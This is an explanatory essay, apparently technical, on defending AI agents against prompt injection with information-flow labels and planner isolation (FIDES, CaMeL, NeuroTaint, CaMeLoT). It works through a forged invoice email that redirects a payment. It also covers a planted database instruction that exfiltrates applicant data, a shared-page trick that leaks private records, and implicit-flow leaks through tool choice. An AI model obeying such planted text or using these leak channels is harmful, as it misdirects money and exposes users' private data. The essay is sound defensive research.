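Suppose the agent has read Harlow Print's email, and the employee then asks it to pay the office rent. The employee states the amount, and the landlord's account is in the register. The agent needs nothing from the email to pay the rent, but it has lost the power to make payments. It can pay the rent in a new session, where the email is not in its context.

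A new session does not help with the invoices. Suppose twelve arrived this week and only Harlow Print's mentioned new bank details. The agent could pay the other eleven suppliers using their registered accounts, but it has to get the amounts from their emails. Those amounts are untrusted information, so if the agent carries them into a new session, the rule applies again. A person then has to approve all twelve payments, although only one involves a disputed account.

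Blocking so much ordinary work can also weaken security, because, as OpenAI warns companies, it can push users towards tools with less oversight. An employee who is tired of approving routine payments might give the agent the bank login. To let the eleven payments through and stop the twelfth, the company needs to know where each amount and account number came from, not just that the agent has read outside email.

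## Labels that track where information came from

Information-flow control can track where information came from. Software attaches a label to every piece of data, works out a label for anything derived from it, and checks the labels before the data can have an effect. Researchers developed the method in the 1970s, largely for military computers that held secrets at different classification levels. Several recent designs apply it to AI agents.

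### Labels, order and joins

Ordinary access control determines who may open a file, but not what happens to the contents afterwards. A clerk who can read a secret file could copy it into a public one. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) proposed rules for where information may flow.

In this model, every object has a label, and an order on the labels determines where information may go. In current notation, A ⊑ B means that information with label A may flow into a place with label B. Anything computed from two inputs takes their join, A ⊔ B, which meets two conditions:

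- A ⊑ A ⊔ B and B ⊑ A ⊔ B, so each input may flow into the result.
- If A ⊑ C and B ⊑ C, then A ⊔ B ⊑ C, so a place that may receive both inputs may also receive anything made from them.

The join is therefore the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both inputs. In Denning's example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and each label lists kinds of information. A letter based on a medical record and a financial one has the label {medical, financial}, and the system may store it only in a file whose label includes both.

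Labels with this structure form a lattice. If every step respects the lattice's order, any sequence of steps does too, so software can check one step at a time without predicting where the data will end up.

### Biba's rules for integrity

Denning's examples concern secrets, but the same structure can protect data from corruption. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for the US Air Force, sets out the Biba model, named after its author. One example is a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs need to read it, but military logistics would depend on it in an emergency, so very few should be able to change it. A secrecy label cannot express both requirements, so the model gives programs and files a separate integrity level.

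It offers three main policies, each of which matches a way of running the Harlow Print agent:

| Policy | What a program may read | What it may change | Harlow Print agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | Only data at least as trustworthy as itself | Anything at or below its own level | Can pay, but may not open the email |
| Low-water mark | Anything, but its level falls to that of the least trustworthy data it has read | Anything at or below its new level | May read the email, but cannot pay afterwards |
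| Ring | Anything, and it keeps its level | Anything at or below its own level | May read the email and pay, and has to judge the email for itself |

The basic agent loop follows the ring policy, under which the model must check what it reads. Most label systems for agents resemble the low-water mark policy.

Costa and colleagues use two integrity labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U. Putting trusted data at the bottom may look upside down, but the order shows where data may flow. Trusted data may go anywhere, while untrusted data may go only where the system accepts it. The joins are:

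T ⊔ T = T
T ⊔ U = U
U ⊔ U = U

One untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted. If the agent adds up eleven amounts from the company's books and one from an email, the total is untrusted, even if it is correct.

Denning proposed having a compiler check, before a program ran, that every information flow in its text was allowed. An agent has no such text to check in advance, because the model chooses each step after seeing the previous result. The labels therefore have to travel with the data while the agent runs, which is called taint tracking. Each operation gives its output the join of its inputs' labels, so anything derived from untrusted content becomes tainted.

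### Labels that list permitted readers

A confidentiality label can be a set of people who may read the data. The join of two such labels is their intersection, because anyone who reads the combined data learns something about both parts.

Suppose the readers of an email are its sender and its recipient, and the readers of the supplier register are the employee and the finance director. The agent drafts a note comparing Harlow Print's new account number with the old one:

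{Harlow Print, employee} ∩ {employee, finance director} = {employee}

The agent may show the note to the employee but may not send it to Harlow Print, which has no right to see the register, or to the finance director, who did not receive the email. Keeping the note from the finance director would be inconvenient, so the company would probably want to make supplier emails readable by the whole finance team.

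A full label pairs the two kinds, so this note has the label (U, {employee}). *APPA* (2026) uses similar pairs, and the label of an agent's run can only become stricter, with fewer readers or less trust. It also handles unlabelled tools by keeping a list of the sources whose labels are still unknown.

### The labelled agent loop

Costa and colleagues add labels to the ordinary agent loop in a system called FIDES. Its simplest version works as follows:

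1. The developer's instructions and the user's request start with the lowest label, trusted and public.
2. When a message arrives, the program adds it to the conversation history. The history's new label is the join of its old label and the message's.
3. The program sends the history and the list of tools to the model. The model's output takes the join of their labels.
4. If the output is a tool call, the choice of tool and every argument take the output's label.
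5. Just before the call runs, a gate checks these labels against the company's policies. If the call breaks a policy, the gate refuses it.
6. If the call passes, the tool runs. Its result takes the join of the labels on the tool choice, the arguments and all the data the tool read. Any stored data the tool changes takes the same label.
7. The result becomes a new message, and the program returns to step 2.

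In step 3, the program cautiously assumes that every part of the context affected the model's output, because nobody can say exactly which parts did. In step 6, the label also stays with stored data. If the agent could copy the emailed account number into the supplier register, the new entry would be untrusted, and so would the result of any later lookup of it.

Tools assign the initial labels to the data they return. A mailbox tool can label a whole email or each field separately. For example, it might label the sender's address as trusted if the mail servers have authenticated it, but label the message body as untrusted. In their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. This gives a clear baseline, but a company has no list of future attacks, so it has to work out which fields outsiders can write to.

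The gate enforces two policies. The integrity policy allows a consequential call only if the join of the labels on the tool choice and all the arguments is trusted. The confidentiality policy allows a call to send an argument through a channel only if everyone who can read that channel is permitted to read the argument.

The agent needs both policies. With only the confidentiality policy, a planted instruction could still make the agent act, though not send data to people without permission to read it. With only the integrity policy, the agent could send private data to an outsider, but only if the decision came from trusted text, so the user presumably intended it. Protecting the £1,840 requires the integrity policy, because a payment to a thief need not reveal anything confidential.

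### One email blocks every later payment

If the Harlow Print agent runs in this loop, its context becomes untrusted as soon as it reads the week's emails:

| Event | Context label | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|
| The employee asks the agent to pay the week's invoices | Trusted | None needed |
| The agent looks up the supplier register | Trusted | None needed |
| The agent reads the week's emails | Untrusted | None needed |
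| The agent tries to pay Harlow Print's new account | Untrusted | Refused |
| The agent tries to pay Harlow Print's old account | Untrusted | Refused |
| The agent tries to pay another supplier's registered account | Untrusted | Refused |
| The employee asks for the rent to go out, and the agent tries to pay it | Untrusted | Refused |

The gate stops the forgery, however persuasive the email is. It also stops the rent and the payments to the other suppliers, a problem called over-tainting. The employee's message about the rent is trusted, but the model produces the payment call from the whole history, which includes the emails. If the employee had made this request before the agent opened the mailbox, the gate would have allowed the payment.

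In this simple form, labels do little better than a limit on the whole session, except that the agent keeps its powers until it reads something untrusted.

The method has had this weakness from the start. MITRE's report criticised its own low-water-mark policy because a program could make the files it needed unmodifiable by reading the wrong thing, and only a restart could fix this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. The full version of FIDES reduces the problem by storing untrusted text in variables hidden from the planner.

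### Explicit and implicit flows

Taint tracking gives a firm guarantee, but only about some kinds of flow. Denning distinguished explicit flows, in which a program transfers data from one place to another, from implicit flows, in which data determines whether something happens. The statement "if a = 0, set b to 0" creates an implicit flow when b starts with a value other than 0. Anyone who sees b afterwards knows whether a was 0, although the program never copied a into b. This is true even if a was not 0 and the program didn't change b.

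Labels that change only while a program runs can miss such flows. Denning's paper gives a short program, devised by Fenton, to show this. The value a is secret, and b and c both start as false and public. The program then has two instructions:

1. If a is false, set c to true.
2. If c is false, set b to true.

The outcome depends on a:

| Secret value of a | After instruction 1 | After instruction 2 |
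|---|---|---|
| True | c is still false and public | b becomes true and stays public |
| False | c becomes true and secret | b is still false and public |

Whether a is true or false, b ends up equal to a but has a public label. When a is true, c stays false, which reveals the secret. But c keeps its old label, because the software updates a label only when it changes a value.

Denning solved this by examining the program in advance and raising the label of everything a condition could have changed. *SPA* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that write a plan before they run it. Each step inside a branch or loop inherits the label of the data that determined whether the step would run. An ordinary agent loop has no plan to examine, and the model could have chosen any tool at any point.

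Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee called explicit secrecy. If any fixed sequence of calls runs on two sets of data that differ only in their secrets, the calls have the same effect on everything public. An outsider may still learn something from which sequence the agent chose, or from timing and message lengths, which the paper's model leaves out.

Suppose the agent reads a confidential memo about plans to drop Harlow Print and then stops ordering from the firm. Harlow Print may guess the reason, although no text from the memo left the company. Implicit flows can also carry exact data. If an outsider can see which of ten tools an agent calls, each call can reveal one digit, so eight calls can reveal an eight-digit account number that appears in none of the calls' arguments. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that ignoring control flow gives the weakest protection where data and control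 are interchangeable, as they clearly are in agents that turn text into actions, because such leaks can then be efficient.

The gap is smaller for payments because the integrity policy also checks the label on the choice of tool. The gate blocks any payment caused by an email, but an email can still persuade the agent not to pay.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can deliberately exploit omissions. In one attack, an outsider gives the agent a shared page that mixes real private records with invented ones and asks it to clean up the page. The agent refuses to delete only the real records, so the outsider can identify them. On a live agent connected to Gmail and the notes service Notion, this attack leaked 34.7% of the private items when a model checked the agent's work for privacy violations.

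FlowSeal, a system by Shim and colleagues, reduced the leak to zero. It labels records by owner, tracks the labels outside the model, and intercepts every call to write or share something. It still needs a separate model call to judge whether a proposed output reveals a protected record, so that part of the check can be wrong.

### Why non-interference would forbid almost everything

Non-interference is a stronger guarantee, under which nothing an outsider can see depends on the secrets. It covers both explicit and implicit flows. Costa and colleagues rejected it for their agent because, once a tool might have read something secret, the agent could no longer call any tool that might change something public.

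The company's mailbox is confidential, so after opening it the Harlow Print agent could not send an outside email, post a public notice or pay a bill. Even a message that said only "thank you" would break the rule, because the decision to send it might depend on something in the mailbox. Explicit secrecy permits such a message if its text carries no confidential label. Web browsers make the same compromise, as does TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on phones.

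A weaker form of non-interference can still be useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* proves such a form for agent programs that track control flow. The guarantee allows for the randomness of language models but does not cover what an outsider might learn from whether a program finishes. The programs can also endorse data where the strict rule would block necessary work.

### Finding the inputs that mattered

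Software could reduce over-tainting by identifying which parts of the context affected an output. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others in which software estimates which messages influenced the model's response, then runs the model again on only those messages and uses the new response. The new response's label can leave out the other messages because they were not in the model's input. The new responses were about as useful as the originals.

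With this method, the Harlow Print agent could probably pay the rent. The payment depends only on the employee's message and the register, so the rerun would leave out the emails and produce a trusted call. One implicit flow would remain if an untrusted message could affect which messages the software kept.

The method would not release the eleven undisputed invoices, because their amounts come from emails. The labels are accurate, but influence is the wrong thing to measure. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between influence and support. A tool's output can sway a decision without justifying it, and a false memory can cause an action without providing any support for it. To pay the eleven invoices, the company needs a rule that accepts an emailed amount but not an emailed account number.

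Other methods measure influence inside the model. *GIF* (2026) calculates how much small changes to each part of the input would alter the output. In one example, a user's private notes included an address that did not affect the answer, and GIF measured no influence from it. A method based on attention, the weights a model gives to earlier text, attributed 9% to the address. GIF's guarantee covers only small changes around the actual input. GIF also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model usually lacks.

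A weak measured influence is not always safe to ignore. *Sightline* (2026) points out that an input can decide a model's output even if the model draws on it only weakly or would give the same output without it. For example, if two emails contain the same forged account number, removing either one leaves the output unchanged because the other still supplies the number. *Sightline* concludes that any method that removes labels must come with a stated rate of missed real flows.

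*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries from each source. These estimates would help with long summaries, where most of the text may come from one document. They are a poor measure of danger for payments, because an eight-digit account number carries less than 27 bits but determines who gets the money.

### How NeuroTaint traces influence

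Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, a system that looks for influence in the record of an agent's run. It builds a graph of what the agent read, stored, retrieved and did, and saves labels alongside stored notes so that it can follow them into later sessions. For each sensitive call, it first looks for content from an untrusted source, using four tests:

1. NeuroTaint adds a unique marker to the source text, where it can, and checks whether the marker appears in the call.
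2. It looks for sequences of characters that the source and the call share.
3. It compares their meanings numerically, which can detect a paraphrase.
4. It repeats the comparison with small pieces of the source, in case one planted sentence is hidden in a long page.

If none of these tests finds a match, NeuroTaint checks whether earlier content influenced the agent's decision. Suppose an email headed "policy update" contains an instruction to forward all mail to an outside address. The agent later forwards an ordinary customer message that contains nothing from that email. NeuroTaint replaces the email with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have forwarded the message. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the email influenced the action.

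Cai and colleagues tested the system on 400 scenarios, 20 in each of 20 agent frameworks. In half, information from an untrusted source was meant to reach or influence a sensitive call. In the other half, the source and the call were both present but unconnected. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini. They ran each scenario five times and counted it as flagged if the system reported a flow in at least three runs. For comparison, they tested a baseline modelled on FIDES:

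| Kind of scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Real flow* | | | |
| Copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Small fragments of a long source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Repeated paraphrase | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Influence on the decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Other real flows | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| *No real flow* | | | |
| Unconnected source and call | 180 | 1 | 94 |
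| Same topic, but no flow | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Content the model could have known already | 6 | 1 | 3 |

NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms, so 92.1% of its reports were correct. The baseline found 108 and raised 106 false alarms.

The comparison is a poor guide to how the labelled loop would perform. The loop taints everything after an untrusted source enters the context, so it should miss very few flows within a session but raise many false alarms. The baseline missed 92 flows and flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which suggests that it did not recognise their tools or data paths.

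NeuroTaint's false alarms matter more for the invoices. It wrongly reported a flow in all 14 scenarios where the source and the call only shared a topic. A week's invoices all share a topic, so NeuroTaint might well link Harlow Print's email to the other eleven payments.

Cai and colleagues also had a second model judge whether the action in each of the 203 flagged cases was unsafe. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 4.6, dismissed all 16 false alarms, but also eight of the 187 real flows.

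### What a model's judgement costs in certainty

The wording of a text cannot cause a join to miss an explicit flow. If the original labels are correct and the software covers every route, anything derived from Harlow Print's email stays untrusted, however many times it is summarized or translated. NeuroTaint gives up this certainty to reduce false alarms. It missed seven of the 42 flows that involved repeated paraphrase, and a forger can keep rewording an email until the system misses it.

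An attacker could also try to manipulate NeuroTaint's test of influence on decisions, because the judging model reads the agent's original history, including the attacker's text. The test removes suspicious sources one at a time. If two emails contain the same false instruction, removing either one might not change the decision, so the test could miss the influence of both. Cai and colleagues also warn that the confidence score the judging model gives with each answer is self-reported and not a calibrated probability.

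NeuroTaint runs after the agent has finished, so it could help the company find out why £1,840 went to the wrong account, but it could not stop the payment. It added an average of 0.25 seconds per run, a short enough delay for routine audits. A developer could adapt the same tests for a gate that runs before each call, but should be careful about letting the gate remove an untrusted label based on the results, because one missed flow could then let a forged payment through. If the gate only adds warnings to calls that the strict labels already allow, a missed flow leaves the company no worse off than before.

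## Planning without seeing untrusted content

The labelled loop blocks the rent payment because the model that proposes it has read the week's emails. If that model never reads them, its context stays trusted and the gate can allow the payment. A different model can read the emails and extract what the job needs, as long as its answers stay hidden from the first model. These designs isolate the planner, the model that chooses tool calls, from untrusted content.

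### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison described the basic design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (April 2023). The planner receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools, on the assumption that an attacker may take control of it at any time. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and stores their results in named variables. The planner sees the variables' names but not their contents.

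If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works as follows:

1. The controller passes the request to the planner.
2. The planner asks the controller to fetch the latest email and call it $VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
4. The planner asks for a summary of $VAR1.
5. The controller sends the text of the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the planner that it is ready.
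6. The planner asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.
7. The controller replaces the name with the summary and displays it.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot delete anything. Its summary may be wrong or repeat the attacker's words, but the planner sees only the variable name "$VAR2".

Willison warns that the quarantined model's text must not reach the planner, even after other models have processed it, because an attack can survive in their output. The planner may receive the quarantined model's answer only if software can check it against a fixed list, such as a list of categories. Users can break the separation by pasting a stranger's text into a request. Willison called his proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets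 untrusted text through would undo the protection.

### A correct plan with a false value

The dual-LLM pattern protects an agent's control flow (which actions happen and in what order) but not its data flow (which values those actions receive). Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed this out in 2025 with an example recounted in Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to find the notes, extract both details, fetch the document and send it. But an attacker who can write in the notes can get the quarantined model to return a different address, so that the assistant takes the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

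The Harlow Print forgery could succeed in the same way if the plan took the account number from the email.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved a similar result with proof-checking software. The method compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is insecure if an attacker can learn something from it that the reference agent would never reveal. In one case, the plan is to have a quarantined model draft a reply to an outsider's email, with access to the user's private notes, and then to send the reply. The reference agent's model bases the reply on the email alone, but a manipulated model quotes the notes, which the agent then sends to the outsider.

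### How CaMeL checks values

Google DeepMind's system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a check on the values that pass between steps:

1. The planner writes a complete program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. It has seen the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the data.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a step needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model for an answer of a stated type, such as an email address.
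3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Anything computed from a value inherits this record.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written for that tool examines the records of the arguments and allows or refuses the call.

In Willison's example, the user wants to send Bob a reminder, and Bob's address is in the user's last email. The program extracts the address, and the interpreter records that it came from the email. The policy allows the message only if the user already trusts the address. Otherwise the system can ask the user.

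This arrangement also improves privacy, because the company that supplies the planner sees the request but none of the emails or files, and a smaller quarantined model could run on the user's own computer. The main burden is writing the policies and keeping them up to date. If the policies are too strict, users may receive so many approval requests that they agree to all of them.

For the Harlow Print job, the planner might write this program:

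```
for email in find_invoice_emails("this week"):
    bill = ask_quarantined("Supplier, amount, number?", email)
    changed = ask_quarantined("New bank details?", email)
    if changed:
        ask_employee(email)
    else:
        pay(register_account(bill.supplier), bill.amount, bill.number)
```

For each invoice, the program checks whether the email announces new bank details. If it does, the program refers the matter to the employee. If not, it pays the account in the supplier register. Because the plan is fixed, no email can add a step. If the employee later asks the agent to pay the rent, the planner writes a new program from that request, and the week's emails have no effect on it.

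The company still needs a payment policy that accepts emailed amounts. The account numbers are harder to classify because they come from the register, but the program looks them up using supplier names from emails. If the interpreter passes on every label, the account numbers count as untrusted too. The policy therefore has to accept an account from the register even when an email determined which entry the program looked up.

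Policies can also block legitimate work. Dongol added labels to the private-notes example, and they prevented the leak however the quarantined model behaved. The labels also blocked the legitimate reply, because the quarantined model had received the notes as input, whether or not it used them. This is over-tainting again, but it affects only the reply and anything derived from it, not every later action.

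### Fixed programs with branches

A CaMeL agent can respond to what it finds, even though the planner finishes the program before anyone opens the mailbox. The fixed program can test values and take different branches depending on the result. Untrusted data can affect which of these existing branches runs, but it cannot add a branch (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*).

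In the Harlow Print program, the content of the email therefore determines whether the agent pays or asks, but only because the planner included the question about bank details in advance.

Branches can also leak information. In another of Dongol's examples, the program sends an outsider a 1 or a 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public constants, so both pass the label check. But if the attacker can make the answer depend on a secret, the outsider learns one bit of it through an implicit flow. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent such leaks by also labelling whatever depends on the branch.

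### How FIDES plans one step at a time

The full version of FIDES, from Costa and colleagues, also combines variables with a quarantined model, but its planner chooses one tool call at a time instead of writing a complete program. It selects the next call after receiving notice that the previous one has finished.

FIDES also hides less from the planner than CaMeL does. When a tool returns a result, the software compares each part's label with the context's label, and puts the part in a variable only if showing it to the planner would make the context's label stricter. For Harlow Print's email, the FIDES planner might see the authenticated sender's address and the date, both of which are hidden from a CaMeL planner, but only a variable name in place of the body.

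When the planner uses a variable in a tool call, the software inserts the contents just before the call runs. The choice of tool can then be trusted even if one of its arguments is not. A policy for sending messages could require a trusted recipient but allow text from a web search in the message.

The planner may also look inside a variable, but the contents then enter its context and taint it. After that, the gate treats the agent's later calls as it would in the simple labelled loop. A FIDES planner that opened Harlow Print's email could tell the employee what was in it, but could no longer make payments on its own. Planners should therefore open variables as late as possible, though they do not always manage to. In one Slack task, GPT-4o lost its trusted status by fetching a list of channels it did not need.

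Because the planner can open variables, hiding them is not a complete defence. With the gate off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent and none against a version that could not open variables. With the gate on, no attacks succeeded against any of the three.

What the planner can see also depends on the initial labels. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o judged the transactions by their amounts, which it could see, and never opened the descriptions. Its context stayed trusted, so the gate allowed the change. But the sender of a payment chooses its amount, so in a real bank an outsider might be able to trigger the password change through the amount alone.

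### Data-independent and data-dependent tasks

Whether isolation gets in the way depends on how much of the plan the agent can settle in advance. Costa and colleagues define this in terms of the different data an agent might find. Let D be the set of possible starting states, such as all the different mailboxes a user might have. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete the task in state d. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

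⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

Otherwise, the task is data-dependent. Forwarding the contents of a variable counts as the same action whatever the variable contains.

Costa and colleagues illustrate the difference between data-independent and data-dependent tasks with three requests about the user's three latest emails. Forwarding them to someone on Slack is data-independent, because the agent can pass them on in a variable. Summarising them first is also data-independent, although a model has to read them. Creating a calendar event only if one of them asks for a meeting is data-dependent, because the emails' content determines whether the agent should create the event.

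The table shows which designs can complete each task if the decision to make a tool call must be based on trusted information. It also includes the emailed to-do list discussed earlier.

| Task | Variables only | Variables and a quarantined model | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward the emails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise and send them | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Create an event if an email asks for a meeting | No | No | Yes, with a branch | Only if the rule allows a yes-or-no answer |
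| Carry out an emailed to-do list | No | No | Only actions the program already includes | Can read the list but not act on it |

An ordinary agent that follows the same rule can't do any of them, because it reads the emails before it acts. FIDES completes the calendar task by asking the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and looking only at the answer. This technically breaks the rule, but a one-bit answer leaves an attacker little room for instructions.

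Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) use "data-dependent" more narrowly, for tasks whose steps appear only in untrusted text. The calendar task is data-independent by their definition, because a planner can write both branches in advance. This explains much of the apparent disagreement about CaMeL, which can handle tasks that depend on data in the broad sense but not an open-ended list of instructions from a stranger.

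Paying the week's invoices is data-dependent in the broad sense because the number of payments varies, but a loop can handle that. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as data-dependent, and 16 of those are in the bank and Slack environments. Many of the bank tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

### When one agent instructs another

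Isolation can fail when agents pass work to each other, even if each one runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent sends requests to a database agent and a messaging agent. The user wanted to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

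The database agent and the coordinator both kept the planted text in variables, so the text did not change their programs. But the coordinator then wrote a request to the messaging agent that included the summary. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and showed it to its planner, which wrote a program that sent the Slack message and also emailed the data to the attacker.

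Multi-CaMeL splits each request into an instruction and data. The instruction goes to the receiving agent's planner, while the data travels separately, with its record of sources, as variables that the planner cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each workplace's tools among several agents, with 949 attack cases for each of five models. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases on average without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and in none with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from older models. Without CaMeL, only 1.5% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5, so the test provides little evidence of how much the design helps protect a recent model.

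Isolation still makes recent models less able to finish tasks. On a separate set of industrial tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the success rates of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 by an average of 13.4 percentage points. With Multi-CaMeL, the average drop was less than one point larger. Success rates fall partly because a CaMeL planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any. The researchers had to add a full description of every tool's output format to get reasonable results.

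### Agents that operate a computer screen

Isolation is hardest for agents that use a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before every click. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this setting. Their planner never sees the screen. It writes the whole program in advance, and a quarantined model that can read images answers questions while the program runs.

Each part of the program queries what is on the screen, compares the answer with an expected state and acts only if they match. To find a weather forecast, for example, the program has to check whether a browser is open and then whether it shows a weather site. It needs a branch for each possibility, including a cookie notice that covers the page.

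These programs are much longer than those for AgentDojo:

| Average per program | AgentDojo | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |

About half of the steps in the computer-use programs are alternatives that do not run.

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as web browsers and spreadsheets. They report that it keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. This figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without isolation. With isolation, the agent completed 62 of them within five attempts, but only 31 on a single attempt. Achieving the 57% in practice therefore requires a way to tell which of the five attempts worked.

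They also report a 19% improvement for a small open model, UI-TARS, but this compares three attempts with isolation to one without. With one attempt each, the isolated agent completed 51 of the 339 automatically scorable tasks, and the ordinary agent completed 60.

The planner mattered more than the model that read the screen. Three very different screen-reading models all had success rates of 65–68% within five attempts on the same 60 tasks. Better planners should therefore improve the results, and current models are considerably stronger than those in the test.

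A version based on FIDES completed about as many tasks, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an ordinary agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL. It has to call the planner with the full history at every step. Foerster and colleagues had to let the FIDES version's planner see yes-or-no results, because otherwise it could not respond to what was on the screen.

An attacker who controls part of a page can still send a fixed program down the wrong branch by making the quarantined model misreport what is there. The program then takes a step that the planner wrote for a different situation. Policies help less with clicks than with ordinary tool calls. A policy can check an email's recipient, but a click is only a pair of coordinates, and its effect depends on what is under the pointer.

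Newer designs let the planner see part of the screen. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes software that covers the whole screen and then uncovers only what the site's operator or the user's own programs control. A model writes the rules for what to uncover by examining the structure of each type of page with all the text removed. The planner may click only in the uncovered areas. On a forum, for example, it might see the menus but not the posts.

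With Qwen3.8-27B, this system completed 86.2% of tasks on one benchmark, compared with 18.5% for Foerster and colleagues' design, and no attack succeeded. The result suggests that much of the earlier loss came from hiding trusted parts of the screen along with the untrusted ones. The design assumes that the user has listed the sites and contacts to trust, and that nobody has taken over those sites.

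*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes another approach, in which the model sees one element of a web page at a time. The text on a button can then affect only the decision about that button. A decoy can still draw the agent away from the part of the page it needs and prevent it from finishing the task.

### Checking the program before it runs

A program written in advance has another advantage, which is that software can examine it before anything happens. CaMeL's policies do not do this. They check each call only when the program reaches it, so the interpreter may discover a missing approval at the last step, after earlier steps have already changed things. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check of the whole program:

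1. Software turns the program into a diagram of states, with an arrow to every step that could come next.
2. It marks each state with the tool call made there, the arguments that may be untrusted and the tools the program has already called.
3. A model checker, a tool that explores every path through such a diagram, tests the rules that apply.
4. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of that path and tries to rewrite the program.

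The rules use temporal logic, which can express the order of events. One rule for a computer security team requires approval before the agent cuts a machine off from the network. Another requires the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. The second rule is hard to express as a check on individual calls, because it concerns something that must happen later.

CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo's tools. Most of the other six depend on facts available only at run time, such as who can read a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check each call. Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks without attacks. In 22 of them, the program did not do what the user wanted. The systems agreed on 59 of the other 75, CaMeL alone blocked nine, and CaMeLoT alone blocked seven. CaMeLoT can be too strict because it treats a value as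 untrusted whenever it cannot determine the value's source in advance.

In a second test, CaMeLoT caught all seven plans that the researchers had deliberately made unsafe, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose most of the faults because CaMeL's policies cannot express them, so the test shows what the added rules can cover but doesn't measure how often such faults occur.

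One of their sample rules forbids any payment whose recipient or amount is untrusted. Before the agent opened the mailbox, the rule would reject a program that took Harlow Print's account number from the email. To pay the week's invoices, the company would have to drop the condition on the amount and require only that every payment go to an account in the register.

Because the model checker explores every branch, such a rule also limits what a false observation can do. A misleading email could still make the program choose wrongly between paying and asking the employee, but neither branch could send money to an account outside the register.

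## Checking the authority behind each part of an action

A rule can treat two arguments of the same payment differently, for example by requiring a registered account but accepting an amount taken from an email. Several systems from 2026 extend this idea to other tool calls by checking the source of each argument separately. Some also check what the call will do and whether it should happen.

### Why one verdict on a whole call is too coarse

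Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the user's boss. The page has to supply the body of the email, but it should not supply the recipient. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, use this example to prove that a gate will make mistakes if it gives the whole call one verdict based on whether outside text influenced it. Two calls to the same email tool are enough to show this:

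| Call | Source of the recipient | Source of the body | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary the user wanted | User | Web page | Allow |
| A hijacked email | Web page | Web page | Refuse |

A gate that checks each call as a whole must either refuse any call containing text from the web, which blocks the summary, or allow such calls, which also allows the hijacked email. A gate that checks each argument separately can require the recipient to come from the user while allowing the body to come from any source.

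CaMeL and FIDES are more fine-grained than Fan and colleagues suggest by classing them as whole-call defences. CaMeL tracks the source of each value, as *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) also notes, and a FIDES policy can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message. But someone has to write those policies for each tool. Fan and colleagues replace them with a small set of roles that software can assign.

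### Roles and ranked sources in PACT

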